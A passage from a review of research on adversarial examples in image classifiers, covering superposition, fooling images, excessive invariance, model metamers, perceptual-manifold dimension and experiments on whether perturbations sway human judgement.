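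Elhage and colleagues then attacked such networks with perturbations whose L2 length was 10% of the average input's. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data would not help, because sharing dimensions is the best solution to this task even with unlimited data. They were hesitant to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

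Gorton and Lewis made a stronger claim in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 networks to represent 100 features with 20 hidden units, using data of different sparsity. Each feature was present in 100% of inputs in the densest data and 10% in the sparsest. Sparser data produced more superposition, and networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to attack. With Elhage and colleagues' attack method, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

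Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, so superposition is not the only thing that varies. Gorton and Lewis think this makes their result an underestimate, because sparse inputs activate fewer ReLUs and should be harder to attack. They also found an unexplained dip in vulnerability where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. This may be because each feature then overlaps only with its opposite, so an attacker does not have many small overlaps to combine.

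Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse direction by training networks on an equal mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs. At a given sparsity, this reduced the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues had seen the same effect, though they needed perturbations 80% as long as the input to eliminate superposition completely. When Gorton and Lewis compared a robust network with a non-robust one in detail, features interfered with each other about twice as much on average in the non-robust network. Adversarial inputs also activated many overlapping features in that network, but not in the robust one.

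However, the robust networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlaps are easier to attack than others. Alternatively, adversarial training may make a network robust partly by other means, such as higher thresholds, and some of the drop in superposition may be a side effect.

### Estimating superposition in image networks

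Nobody knows the true features of a network trained on photographs, so researchers estimate them. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18, an image-recognition network, one with ordinary training on ImageNet and three with adversarial training at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. This held whether an autoencoder could use 8, 16 or 32 features at a time.

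Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that robust networks have less superposition, since crowded features are harder to separate. They say they cannot think of another change that would lower the error. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) object in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the error may depend on other, untested factors. Suppose adversarial training reduces the number of features in a 512-neuron layer from 400 to 300. The features need not overlap in either case, but the smaller set would probably be easier for an autoencoder to rebuild.

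Gorton and Lewis also counted the features active in each image. In the last stage of ResNet18, the average rose from 126 for ordinary images to 351 for images altered with PGD, as expected if attacks work by activating many features slightly. A one-step attack raised it only to 128. The comparison did not include images with random noise, so the increase under PGD might partly reflect how an autoencoder responds to any unfamiliar input.

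Another estimate gives a different picture. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders, but they calculated an effective number of features,

$$F=e^{-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i},$$

where p is a feature's share of the total activation. Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one has 97% and the others 1% each, F is only about 1.2. In toy models with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition.

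Bereska and colleagues found that when the task was simple and the network had plenty of capacity, adversarial training increased the effective number of features while making the network more robust. The number fell on harder tasks or in smaller networks. The researchers conclude that the results contradict the simple hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. But more features do not necessarily mean more interference, because a layer with spare capacity can add features without making them overlap more.

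A more direct test would change the amount of superposition throughout a real network and measure its robustness. Nobody has a method for doing this, but researchers can control how much features overlap in a single layer.

### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studied the last layer of a classifier, where the features are the classes. Each class has a list of weights, which is its direction, and the class's score measures how far the activations lie in that direction. Researchers can read these directions from the weights without an autoencoder. If the layer receives fewer activations than there are classes, the directions can't all be perpendicular.

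They began with an artificial task. Each input contains a block of numbers for every class, and the correct answer is the class whose block has the largest sum. They could therefore calculate whether a perturbation had changed the correct answer, without asking a person. A linear network had to solve the task with fewer hidden units than classes.

To raise the score of class B relative to class A as much as possible within an L2 budget, the best perturbation is

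$$\delta\;\propto\;W^{\top}(w_B-w_A),$$

where W is the matrix that turns the input into hidden activations and the w's are the class directions. In the trained networks, the numbers for each class activated roughly that class's own direction. The attack therefore changes the numbers for a third class C in proportion to w_C·(w_B − w_A).

For example, suppose A has the direction (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (1, −1)/√2. The formula gives −1 for A, +1 for B and about −1.4 for C. The attacker should therefore change the numbers for C most, although they do not affect whether A or B has the larger total. If C instead has the direction (1, 1)/√2, the result is 0 and the attack does not change the numbers for C. Both networks fit three classes into two dimensions, so the amount of compression alone does not determine the attack.

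The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 means the same direction and random directions score about 0. But the formula gives the best attack on any linear network of this form, whether or not its features overlap, so, as Shi and colleagues point out, it does not by itself establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

The control experiments are stronger evidence. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many hidden units as classes, the class directions became perpendicular and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. Robust accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five hidden units but 11.1% with eight classes in two units, so the number of classes can't explain the difference. When they forced one class direction to stay perpendicular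 to the rest, attacks between the other classes left that class's numbers unchanged.

The overlaps also predicted whether attacks on one network would transfer to another. If one network's arrangement of directions is a rotated copy of another's, the two networks have the same overlaps and the same best attack. The researchers trained networks from different random starting weights. When the classes' numbers were unrelated in the training data, the networks arranged their directions differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes tended to appear in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often appeared together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

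### The same test on photographs

Stevinson and colleagues next inserted a narrow layer just before the last layer of vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches. For each successful attack, they measured how the perturbation pushed the image towards or away from each class and compared this with the pattern the overlaps predicted. They left out the original and target classes, which would have inflated the match. One attack that made the network label a truck as a car also pushed the image towards "ship" and away from "horse", as the overlaps predicted.

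On CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.89 with two neurons in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten, one for each class. In ResNet-50 networks, it also fell, from 0.80 to 0.33. This is partly expected, because two dimensions leave few ways to move an image from one class to another, so successful attacks will tend to resemble the prediction. The researchers also trained vision transformers without a narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions that the activations mainly used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

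However, reducing the overlap did little to improve robustness. As the narrow layer widened from two neurons to ten, the average size of the overlap between classes fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Among images that the networks classified correctly before the attack, the share that were still classified correctly under attack fell from about 20% to 15%.

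Stevinson and colleagues contrast this with accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images, which rose from 50.2% to 77.2%. They conclude that adversarial vulnerability is not just a result of low capacity. But the same figures suggest that overlap in the last layer isn't the main reason these networks are fragile, since they stayed fragile after most of that overlap was gone. Overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, could still be responsible. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

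### Interference without overlapping features

A similar weakness can arise without superposition. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) studied inputs that each combine a few of many perpendicular features. They proved that ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network leaves small traces of many features, which they call a dense mixture, in each neuron's weights.

In the earlier example, a neuron for one feature would also give a weight of 0.05 to each of 99 others. Ordinary inputs contain few of those features, so the mixture hardly affects accuracy, but an attacker who adds 0.1 of each shifts the neuron's input by about 0.5. The mixture comes from how gradient descent builds up the weights, not from a lack of capacity, and it forms even with unlimited training data.

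On this account, adversarial training removes the mixtures but keeps most of what each neuron has learned. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Allen-Zhu and Li found that most neurons' weights pointed in much the same direction before and after adversarial training, even though the robust accuracy of a ResNet-34 rose from 0% to over 42%. A wider layer should reduce interference that comes from crowding, but it won't necessarily help if mixtures are the cause.

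### How superposition fits with useful patterns in the data

Ilyas and colleagues' explanation is about which patterns predict the label, while superposition is about how a network stores them, so both could be true. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial perturbations contain overlapping combinations of useful features, which would explain why networks can learn from relabelled adversarial examples. Under both explanations, making a network more robust should make it less accurate, either because it gives up fragile patterns or because it has to store fewer features.

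They differ on whether a larger network would avoid this trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, every highly accurate classifier is fragile, whatever its size, because the weak features themselves are easy to reverse. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps those that affect the decision. A network large enough to keep these directions from overlapping could then be both accurate and robust.

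The explanations also lead to different predictions about transfer. If attacks work through useful patterns, they should transfer between accurate networks that rely on the same patterns, even if the networks arrange those patterns differently internally, whereas attacks that work through interference should transfer only when the arrangements are similar. Nakkiran's non-transferring adversarial examples could exploit overlaps specific to the network they were made for.

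Ordinary PGD attacks are harder to interpret, because networks trained on the same photographs tend to share both patterns and arrangements. Stevinson and colleagues found an exception when they took a vision transformer pretrained on millions of other photographs and trained it further on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was close to 100%, and the arrangement of the classes varied randomly between runs. Attacks should transfer poorly between such networks if transfer depends on overlap in the last layer, but they should still transfer if it depends on shared useful patterns. A fair test would need networks that were pretrained separately, because copies of the same pretrained network may also share overlaps in their earlier layers.

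## Inputs that look different to people but the same to a model

Most explanations of adversarial examples concern excess sensitivity. The gap also includes excess invariance, in which a network gives the same answer to images that people see as completely different.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm to produce unrecognisable images that networks classify with near certainty. The algorithm starts with random pixels and makes random changes. It keeps a changed image if the network gives it higher confidence for some class than it gave any earlier image, then changes it further. For each of the ten MNIST digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced static that a network classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

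AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, was harder to fool in this way. After 20,000 rounds, its median confidence across 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although it reached 99% for 45 of them. The researchers then evolved small programs that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce stripes, symmetry and repetition. AlexNet's median confidence in these images was 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, similar to its confidence in natural images.

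Many of the patterns contain part of an object from the class the network assigns them. The "baseball" image, for example, has red stitching on a white background. When the researchers removed some copies of a repeated element, AlexNet's confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that networks tend to learn the parts of an object rather than its overall structure.

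Their main explanation is that a classifier learns how probable each class is for a given image, but not how probable the image itself is. A network computes its confidence by comparing the class scores. If the score for "cat" is 7 points above each of nine other scores, the standard formula gives "cat" a probability of about 99%, even if the image is random static. Training places the boundaries between photographs of different classes, but each class's region extends far into parts of the input space that contain no photographs.

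One attempted remedy was to add a class for fooling images and retrain the network. This failed on MNIST, where after 15 rounds of retraining the algorithm still found new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, retraining lowered the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the network had partly learned to recognise the style of the drawing programs. It also put 45 of 70 images from similar programs into the new class, although people had bred those images to look like real objects.

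### Changing the content but not the answer

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, changed what an image shows while keeping a network's output fixed. They define an invariance-based adversarial example as an altered image x\* for which

$$o(x^{*})\neq o(x)\quad\text{and}\quad D(x^{*})=D(x),$$

where o is the answer a person would give and D is the classifier's answer.

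If changes can be of any size, the altered panda illustrates both halves of the gap. It shows excess sensitivity when compared with the original panda. It also shows excess invariance when compared with a photograph of a gibbon, because GoogLeNet labels both images "gibbon" although people see different animals.

Some invariance is necessary because a network that turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,000 class scores has to discard most of the image, including, for example, where an animal is standing. To see what a network discards, Jacobsen and colleagues built one that can run backwards. It has as many outputs as inputs and loses no information, but only 1,000 of the outputs are used as class scores, and the rest don't affect the classification.

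Researchers combined the class scores from one image with the outputs from another that the network ignores when classifying, then ran the network backwards to obtain an image that produces both. The result looked like the second image, yet the network gave it exactly the first image's probabilities for all 1,000 classes. This network was about as accurate on ImageNet as ResNet-18. The widely used ResNet-152 cannot be run backwards, so they used a gradient search to match the scores approximately, and found the same failure.

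"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes the problem to the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using everything in the image that bears on it. If red stitching were enough to identify every baseball in the training set, the loss would do little to make the network learn that baseballs are round. The paper proposes a loss that adds a second classifier, which tries to guess the class from the outputs the main classifier ignores, and penalises the network when the second classifier succeeds. The paper reports that this reduces excess invariance, but the method requires a network whose input can be reconstructed from its outputs.

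### When robustness training goes too far

If adversarial training allows changes large enough to alter how people would label an image, the network learns to ignore changes that matter.

For example, suppose the only difference between a 1 and a 7 is the length of the top stroke. Every 1 in the training set has a stroke of 0 pixels, every 7 has a stroke of 10, and people read the digit as a 7 once the stroke reaches 3. A classifier that switches at 5 pixels tolerates the largest change in both directions, so robustness training favours it. But it labels a digit with a 4-pixel stroke as a 1, which people read as a 7. Testing on ordinary images would never reveal this mistake because none has a stroke of that length.

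Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that standard data sets can produce overly invariant classifiers, because some features predict the label even under changes that should alter it. They also attacked networks that were mathematically guaranteed to give the same answer for any change up to a set size. They found changes within that size that led human labellers to choose a different class, so the networks were guaranteed to misclassify the changed images.

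Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, likewise reports that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. This conflict depends on how large the perturbations are. If people cannot see a change of 8/255, it cannot alter their answer, so training a network to ignore it does no harm of this kind.

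### Metamers in vision and hearing

Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but that a given system represents as the same. For instance, a mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light because each of the eye's three types of colour sensor responds equally to both. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks and tested whether people could recognise them.

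To make a metamer, researchers recorded a network's activations at one stage of processing for a natural image or sound. They then used gradient descent to change white noise until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. Every later stage depends only on that one, so the rest of the network also responded almost identically. The researchers kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than those of random pairs of natural stimuli matched each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the original.

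The test was whether people could recognize a metamer, even if they could tell it apart from the original. For images, they chose from 16 categories. For sounds, they identified the word in the middle of a two-second clip from a list of 793. If a network has the same invariances as people, people should be able to recognize metamers made from any of its stages.

None of the ten vision networks produced metamers that people could reliably recognise at every stage. People recognised those from early stages well, but their accuracy fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones, where many of the images looked like noise. Their wrong answers showed no reliable pattern. Two speech-recognition networks gave similar results, and their late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

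Feather and colleagues also ruled out several simple explanations. The same problem appeared in networks trained without labels and in networks trained to rely more on shape, using images with altered textures.

Starting from white noise may make unrecognisable metamers easier to find. When the researchers added a preference for smooth images to the search, people recognised more of the results, though still far fewer than natural images. The experiment therefore cannot measure what share of a network's metamers people would recognise. But if a network had the same invariances as people, the search would find no unrecognisable metamers, wherever it began.

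Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise in both vision and hearing, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. For the sound networks, perturbing the cochleagram, a representation of frequencies over time modelled on the inner ear, helped more than perturbing the raw sound wave. Even so, many metamers from late network stages remained unrecognisable.

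More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73 across 26 vision networks, but this mostly reflected the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31, which was not statistically significant.

People were better at recognising a network's metamers when other networks could recognise them too. Feather and colleagues infer that much of the gap between people and networks comes from invariances that are specific to each network and that the task doesn't require.

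### Large changes that keep the label

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual attack. Instead of looking for a small change that alters the answer, he looked for a large change that preserves it:

$$D(x,x')>\varepsilon_l \quad\text{and}\quad f(x')=y,$$

where D is the distance between the original x and the altered image x', f is the classifier and y is the correct label. Each step changes the image to lower the loss for the correct label. If the image is still too close to the original, the algorithm pushes it out to the minimum distance ε_l.

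The attacked CIFAR-10 network still gave every image its correct label, with nearly 100% confidence. Borji estimated how much recognisable content remained by testing a second network, which had a different design and was not used in the attack, and by asking five people to classify the images. He repeated both tests with random noise of the same L2 length.

| Nominal L2 distance from the original | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
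|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked network, altered images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second network, altered images | 96.5% | 80% | 64% | 48.5% |
| Second network, random noise | 54% | 20% | 15% | 14.5% |
| People, altered images | 88% | 63% | 37% | 8% |
| People, random noise | 81% | 50% | 44% | 5% |

The human figures are rough, since they come from 260 judgements by five participants. The 8% is one correct answer out of 12. At that distance, participants chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time.

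People did about as badly with random noise as with the altered images, so the size of the change may be enough to explain why they could not recognise them. The attack's special effect is on the network it targets, which scored 100% because the search selected images that it would still classify correctly. The second network handled random noise much worse than people did at distances of 2.5 to 8, which suggests that networks are not generally better at recognising damaged images.

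This is a failure even though the network's answer still matches the original photograph. Being able to read a nearly illegible digit makes someone a better reader, but a network that labels fooling images made from static as "cat" is not detecting a hidden cat, and users cannot tell from its confidence whether an image is still legible.

Adversarial training did not help. A network with 45% robust accuracy still kept the same label for every altered image at the largest distance. Robust accuracy measures performance only under smaller changes. Borji reports almost no correlation between robust accuracy and resistance to his attack, but nearly every network failed completely, so there was little variation to correlate.

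Checks based on the network's confidence flagged none of the altered images. A detector that measures how far an image's internal features are from those of ordinary photographs flagged all of them. Once the attacker included this distance in the search, the detector flagged none, and the network's label still stayed the same at least 99% of the time.

### Perceptual manifolds and their dimension

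Salvatore and colleagues argue that excess invariance also explains excess sensitivity. If a network assigns a vast range of images to "cat", some of them will probably lie close to any photograph of a dog. The researchers call the full set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class its perceptual manifold:

$$\mathrm{PM}=\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}.$$

Nobody can list every image in such a set, so the researchers sampled it by running their gradient search from random noise up to a million times. They then measured how many directions the resulting images varied in.

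Their main measure is the participation ratio,

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where each λ is the variance of the images in one of D perpendicular directions. If three directions each have a variance of 1 and the rest have none, the ratio is 3. If one of the three has a variance of 100 instead, the ratio is only 1.04, because nearly all the variation is in a single direction.

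The researchers compared networks using photographs of the same classes. One network, CLIP, is trained to match images with text, so for it they sampled images that strongly matched a phrase such as "a photo of a cat".

| Network | Values per image | Participation ratio, network's images | Participation ratio, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
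| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | about 10 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second estimate compares each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, it gave at least 500 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs.

Salvatore and colleagues call this difference "exponential misalignment" because volume grows exponentially with dimension. A region ten units wide in every direction contains 10¹⁰ unit cubes in 10 dimensions and 10³⁰⁶⁰ in 3,060 dimensions.

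The researchers set a strict threshold for CLIP, requiring a similarity of 0.6 between image and text, whereas natural photographs typically score about 0.3 and white noise about 0.25. They also sampled images for a meaningless string of letters, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". These images had about the same dimension as those for real phrases, and all looked like noise. CLIP therefore gives very high similarity scores to images with no recognisable connection to the text.

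### How dimension relates to distance

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the manifold with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that has d dimensions in a space of D. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\;\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R\right\}^2 ,$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. In each of them the random image and the ellipsoid's centre differ by two random values between 0 and 1, and the square of that difference averages 1/6. The second term covers the ellipsoid's own directions, and it is zero unless the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge.

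They drew the radii uniformly between 6 and 30, so R is about 19.3. With D = 3,072, the second term is zero for both d = 20 and d = 1,500. The first term is 3,052/6, or about 509, for d = 20, and it falls to 262 for d = 1,500. Two random images have an average squared distance of 512, so a 20-dimensional ellipsoid is hardly closer to a random image than a single random point is.

At the full 3,072 dimensions, the first term disappears and the formula gives (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, but the paper's text gives a distance of about 50. The figures differ because the derivation in the appendix replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere of radius R. An ellipsoid with many short axes is further away than that sphere, and finding the nearest point on the ellipsoid itself gives about 52. The approximation is therefore poor at full dimension, though the distance still falls steeply as the dimension rises.

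The ellipsoid doesn't explain why adversarial perturbations are so small. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, which is about four times as far as an attacker can move an image by changing every value by the full 8/255. The researchers acknowledge that dimension alone cannot determine the distance either. A tiny ball around one photograph has all 3,072 dimensions and is still far from most other images.

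### Eighteen networks

If this account is right, more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions, and those manifolds should be further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of which had undergone some form of robustness training.

Both held, with the participation ratio falling from about 3,060 for the standard network to about 250 for the most robust ones, and the squared distance from a random image rising from close to zero to about 600. Starting the searches from photographs instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances but much the same ranking of the networks. The researchers found the same trends in a smaller group of ImageNet networks.

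The sampled images also became recognisable in some classes at higher robust accuracy. For a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the images in every class still looked like noise, and the participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. For a network with 71.07%, people could recognise the deer, dog and horse images, whose classes had participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140.

These results do not establish that high dimension causes vulnerability. Nobody trained the networks specifically to reduce the dimension, and robustness training changes much else about a network. The 90% threshold is also harder for robust networks to reach, which probably shrinks their manifolds. Standard networks often give ordinary photographs a confidence of 95% or more, while robust ones typically give 60 to 70% to the photographs they classify correctly. A stronger test would set the threshold relative to each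 network's usual confidence, or train a network to have a lower-dimensional manifold and then measure its robustness.

### Does the random starting point inflate the dimension?

The samples begin as random noise, which varies equally in all directions. A million noise images, before any search, would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the 3,060 reported for the standard CIFAR-10 network. A million noise images of ImageNet size would have a ratio of about 130,800, and the reported value is "over 130,000".

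The search barely changes the images for a standard network, so they keep the dimension they started with. The researchers' analysis shows that the finished images have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise. If the search began with photographs of trucks instead, the finished "cat" images would vary almost exactly as truck photographs do, with a participation ratio of about 10, because tiny perturbations are usually enough to make a standard network call a truck a cat. The measured dimension of the same manifold could therefore be 3,060 or 10, depending on where the search began.

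This also weakens the two predictions as separate evidence. If a network's manifold is far from random images, the search has to change the noise more, and the finished images are likely to lose more of the noise's dimension. The participation ratio and the distance may then both measure how much the search changed the noise. The gibberish control has the same problem, since images for any phrase start from the same kind of noise.

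The result isn't just an artefact, because every finished image belongs to the manifold. Images that the network classifies as "cat" with high confidence therefore exist close to random images throughout the space.

An earlier method supports the high dimension without starting from noise. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), Fort, Cubuk and colleagues started from a training photograph of a class other than the target and allowed it to change only along d randomly chosen directions. They searched for an image that the network assigned to the target class with at least 50% probability, and increased d until the search reliably succeeded.

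In three dimensions, a random line usually misses another line but usually hits a plane, because two flat objects generally meet only if their dimensions add up to at least three. Similarly, if a random d-dimensional slice of a 3,072-dimensional space reliably meets the "cat" region, that region has an effective dimension of about 3,072 − d. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reliably meet every class's region, so each region had an effective dimension of more than 3,000. Fort and colleagues also tried other kinds of starting point and found no effect.

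The effective dimension of these regions also depends on distance, because a small region nearby can be as easy to hit as a large one further away. The result confirms that a few dozen random directions are enough to turn one class into another, but it doesn't separate the effect of dimension from that of distance.

The two studies also link high dimension to different outcomes. Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and to blurred or otherwise degraded images. More training data and wider networks also raised the dimension, while random labels lowered it. The 2026 result concerns adversarial perturbations and covers a much wider range of dimensions, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other, but together they mean that a lower dimension is not a sign of robustness in general.

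### Which images would people accept?

Salvatore and colleagues compare all the images that a network accepts as cats with natural photographs alone. But people also accept many other images as cats, including each of those photographs with faint noise added. Any pixel can change slightly without affecting their answer, so the set of images that people accept also extends in all 3,072 directions. People and networks therefore do not differ in dimension if it means the number of directions in which an image can change and still be accepted.

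This objection applies less to the participation ratio, because the ratio depends on how much images vary in each direction. If the pixel values in a class of photographs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the participation ratio is 10, adding independent random noise of up to 8/255 to every value raises the ratio to only about 10.1. Noise with an L2 length of 5, at which the people in Borji's pilot still recognised half the images, raises it to about 13. Faint noise therefore cannot raise the ratio from 10 to 3,060.

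Including other kinds of images might narrow the gap. People can recognise cats in line drawings, silhouettes, photographic negatives and pictures with strange colours, which the photographs in CIFAR-10 don't represent well. The set of all images that people would call a cat could have a participation ratio much higher than 10, though samples from it would not look like white noise.

Even the figure for photographs is in dispute. Fort and colleagues reported a participation ratio of about 260 for CIFAR-10 classes, which would mean that the most robust networks already match photographs. But they also reported that about 98 directions account for 90% of the variance, which limits the participation ratio to at most 98/0.81, or about 121, under the formula that Salvatore and colleagues use. The 260 must therefore come from a different calculation or an error, so it is not good evidence against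 the lower figure.

A fairer comparison would sample the human side directly. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) begins to do this for images that people cannot tell apart. The method changes a photograph along a direction taken from a network's internal features. A participant briefly sees the original and the changed image, then a third image identical to one of them, and has to say which one it matches. The program uses the answers to adjust the size of the change until it finds the point where people begin to notice it.

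The experiment covered 18 directions, far too few to estimate a dimension that could run into the thousands. It also measured which changes people fail to notice, a much stricter standard than whether they would still call the picture a cat. Researchers could use the same adaptive procedure to test when people stop calling it a cat, but they would need judgments in many more directions to compare the result with a network's perceptual manifold.

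## Experiments with people: whether the same changes sway human judgement

A network's changed answer counts as a mistake only if people would still give the original one. Researchers long assumed that people would, because the altered images looked unchanged to the researchers themselves. Since 2018, several groups have tested this assumption on other people. The results depend on the size of the perturbation, the network used to design it and the question participants were asked.

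### Whether people notice the change

As part of a study of monkey neurons, *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022), Guo, Lee and colleagues tested how small a perturbation people can detect. They showed 50 people, recruited online, two images one after the other, for a tenth of a second each, and asked whether the images were identical. In half of the trials, one image was a perturbed copy of the other. When the perturbation had an L2 length of 1, which is less than 1/255 per value on average, people were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were paying attention, since they were right 97.4% of the time when the two images showed different scenes.

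Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked people whether images had been perturbed. People almost always missed the smallest changes but noticed larger ones, apparently those of 4/255 and 8/255, with some consistency. The standard budget of 8/255 is therefore not strictly invisible. But someone can notice faint speckle on a photograph of a cat and still call it a cat, so experiments that test whether perturbations change people's judgement matter more than those that test whether people notice them.

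### Brief glimpses

People who have plenty of time name everyday objects almost perfectly, which would hide any small effect of a perturbation. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues therefore showed each photograph for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that interrupted further processing. They also hoped the short exposures would limit feedback from later stages of vision to earlier ones, because the networks they used have no such feedback. The 38 participants pressed one of two buttons to say whether they had seen a cat or a dog. Other sessions used spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage.

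The researchers could not compute a gradient for a person, so they relied on perturbations transferring from networks to people. They gave each of ten networks an extra layer that blurred the image towards its edges, as the eye does, and then searched for perturbations that fooled all ten at once. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255 of its range, four times the standard limit. The perturbations were visible on the screen, but too weak to change what an unhurried person would generally call the object.

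Any visible perturbation could cause errors by making the picture harder to see. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, which keeps its strength and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. The upright perturbations fooled two networks not used to find them on 57% to 89% of images, depending on the class and condition. The flipped ones changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

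The upright perturbations also caused more human errors than the flipped ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and estimated the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The effect varied considerably between participants. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of the 35 were less accurate with upright perturbations than with flipped ones.

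An upright perturbation might still cause more errors than a flipped one simply by covering the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 other people unlimited time to view the cat and dog images, the error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. They accept that hidden details may explain some of the original effect.

But hidden details can't explain another result from Elsayed and colleagues. In some trials neither button was correct. A participant sorting cats from dogs might briefly see an aeroplane, perturbed towards "dog" with a budget of 40/255. An aeroplane has no cat or dog details to hide, and a perturbation that merely spoiled the picture would leave people choosing "dog" half the time. For all three pairs of classes, participants chose the class the perturbation targeted significantly more than half the time.

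### Guessing a network's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can work out which label a network has given to a strange image. They used mainly fooling images, including 48 of the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved. When 200 participants chose between the network's label and a random label from the same set, they picked the network's 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In a harder version, participants chose from all 48 labels, and 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance.

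Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) showed in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that participants counted toward the 88% if they matched the network on as few as two of the 48 images. Someone guessing among the 48 labels would match it on one image on average, and half of the participants with exactly one match were counted too. By this method, 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing with the network. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of images on which a person and the network gave the same label. This was about 10%, compared with 2% for guessing. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on half of the images.

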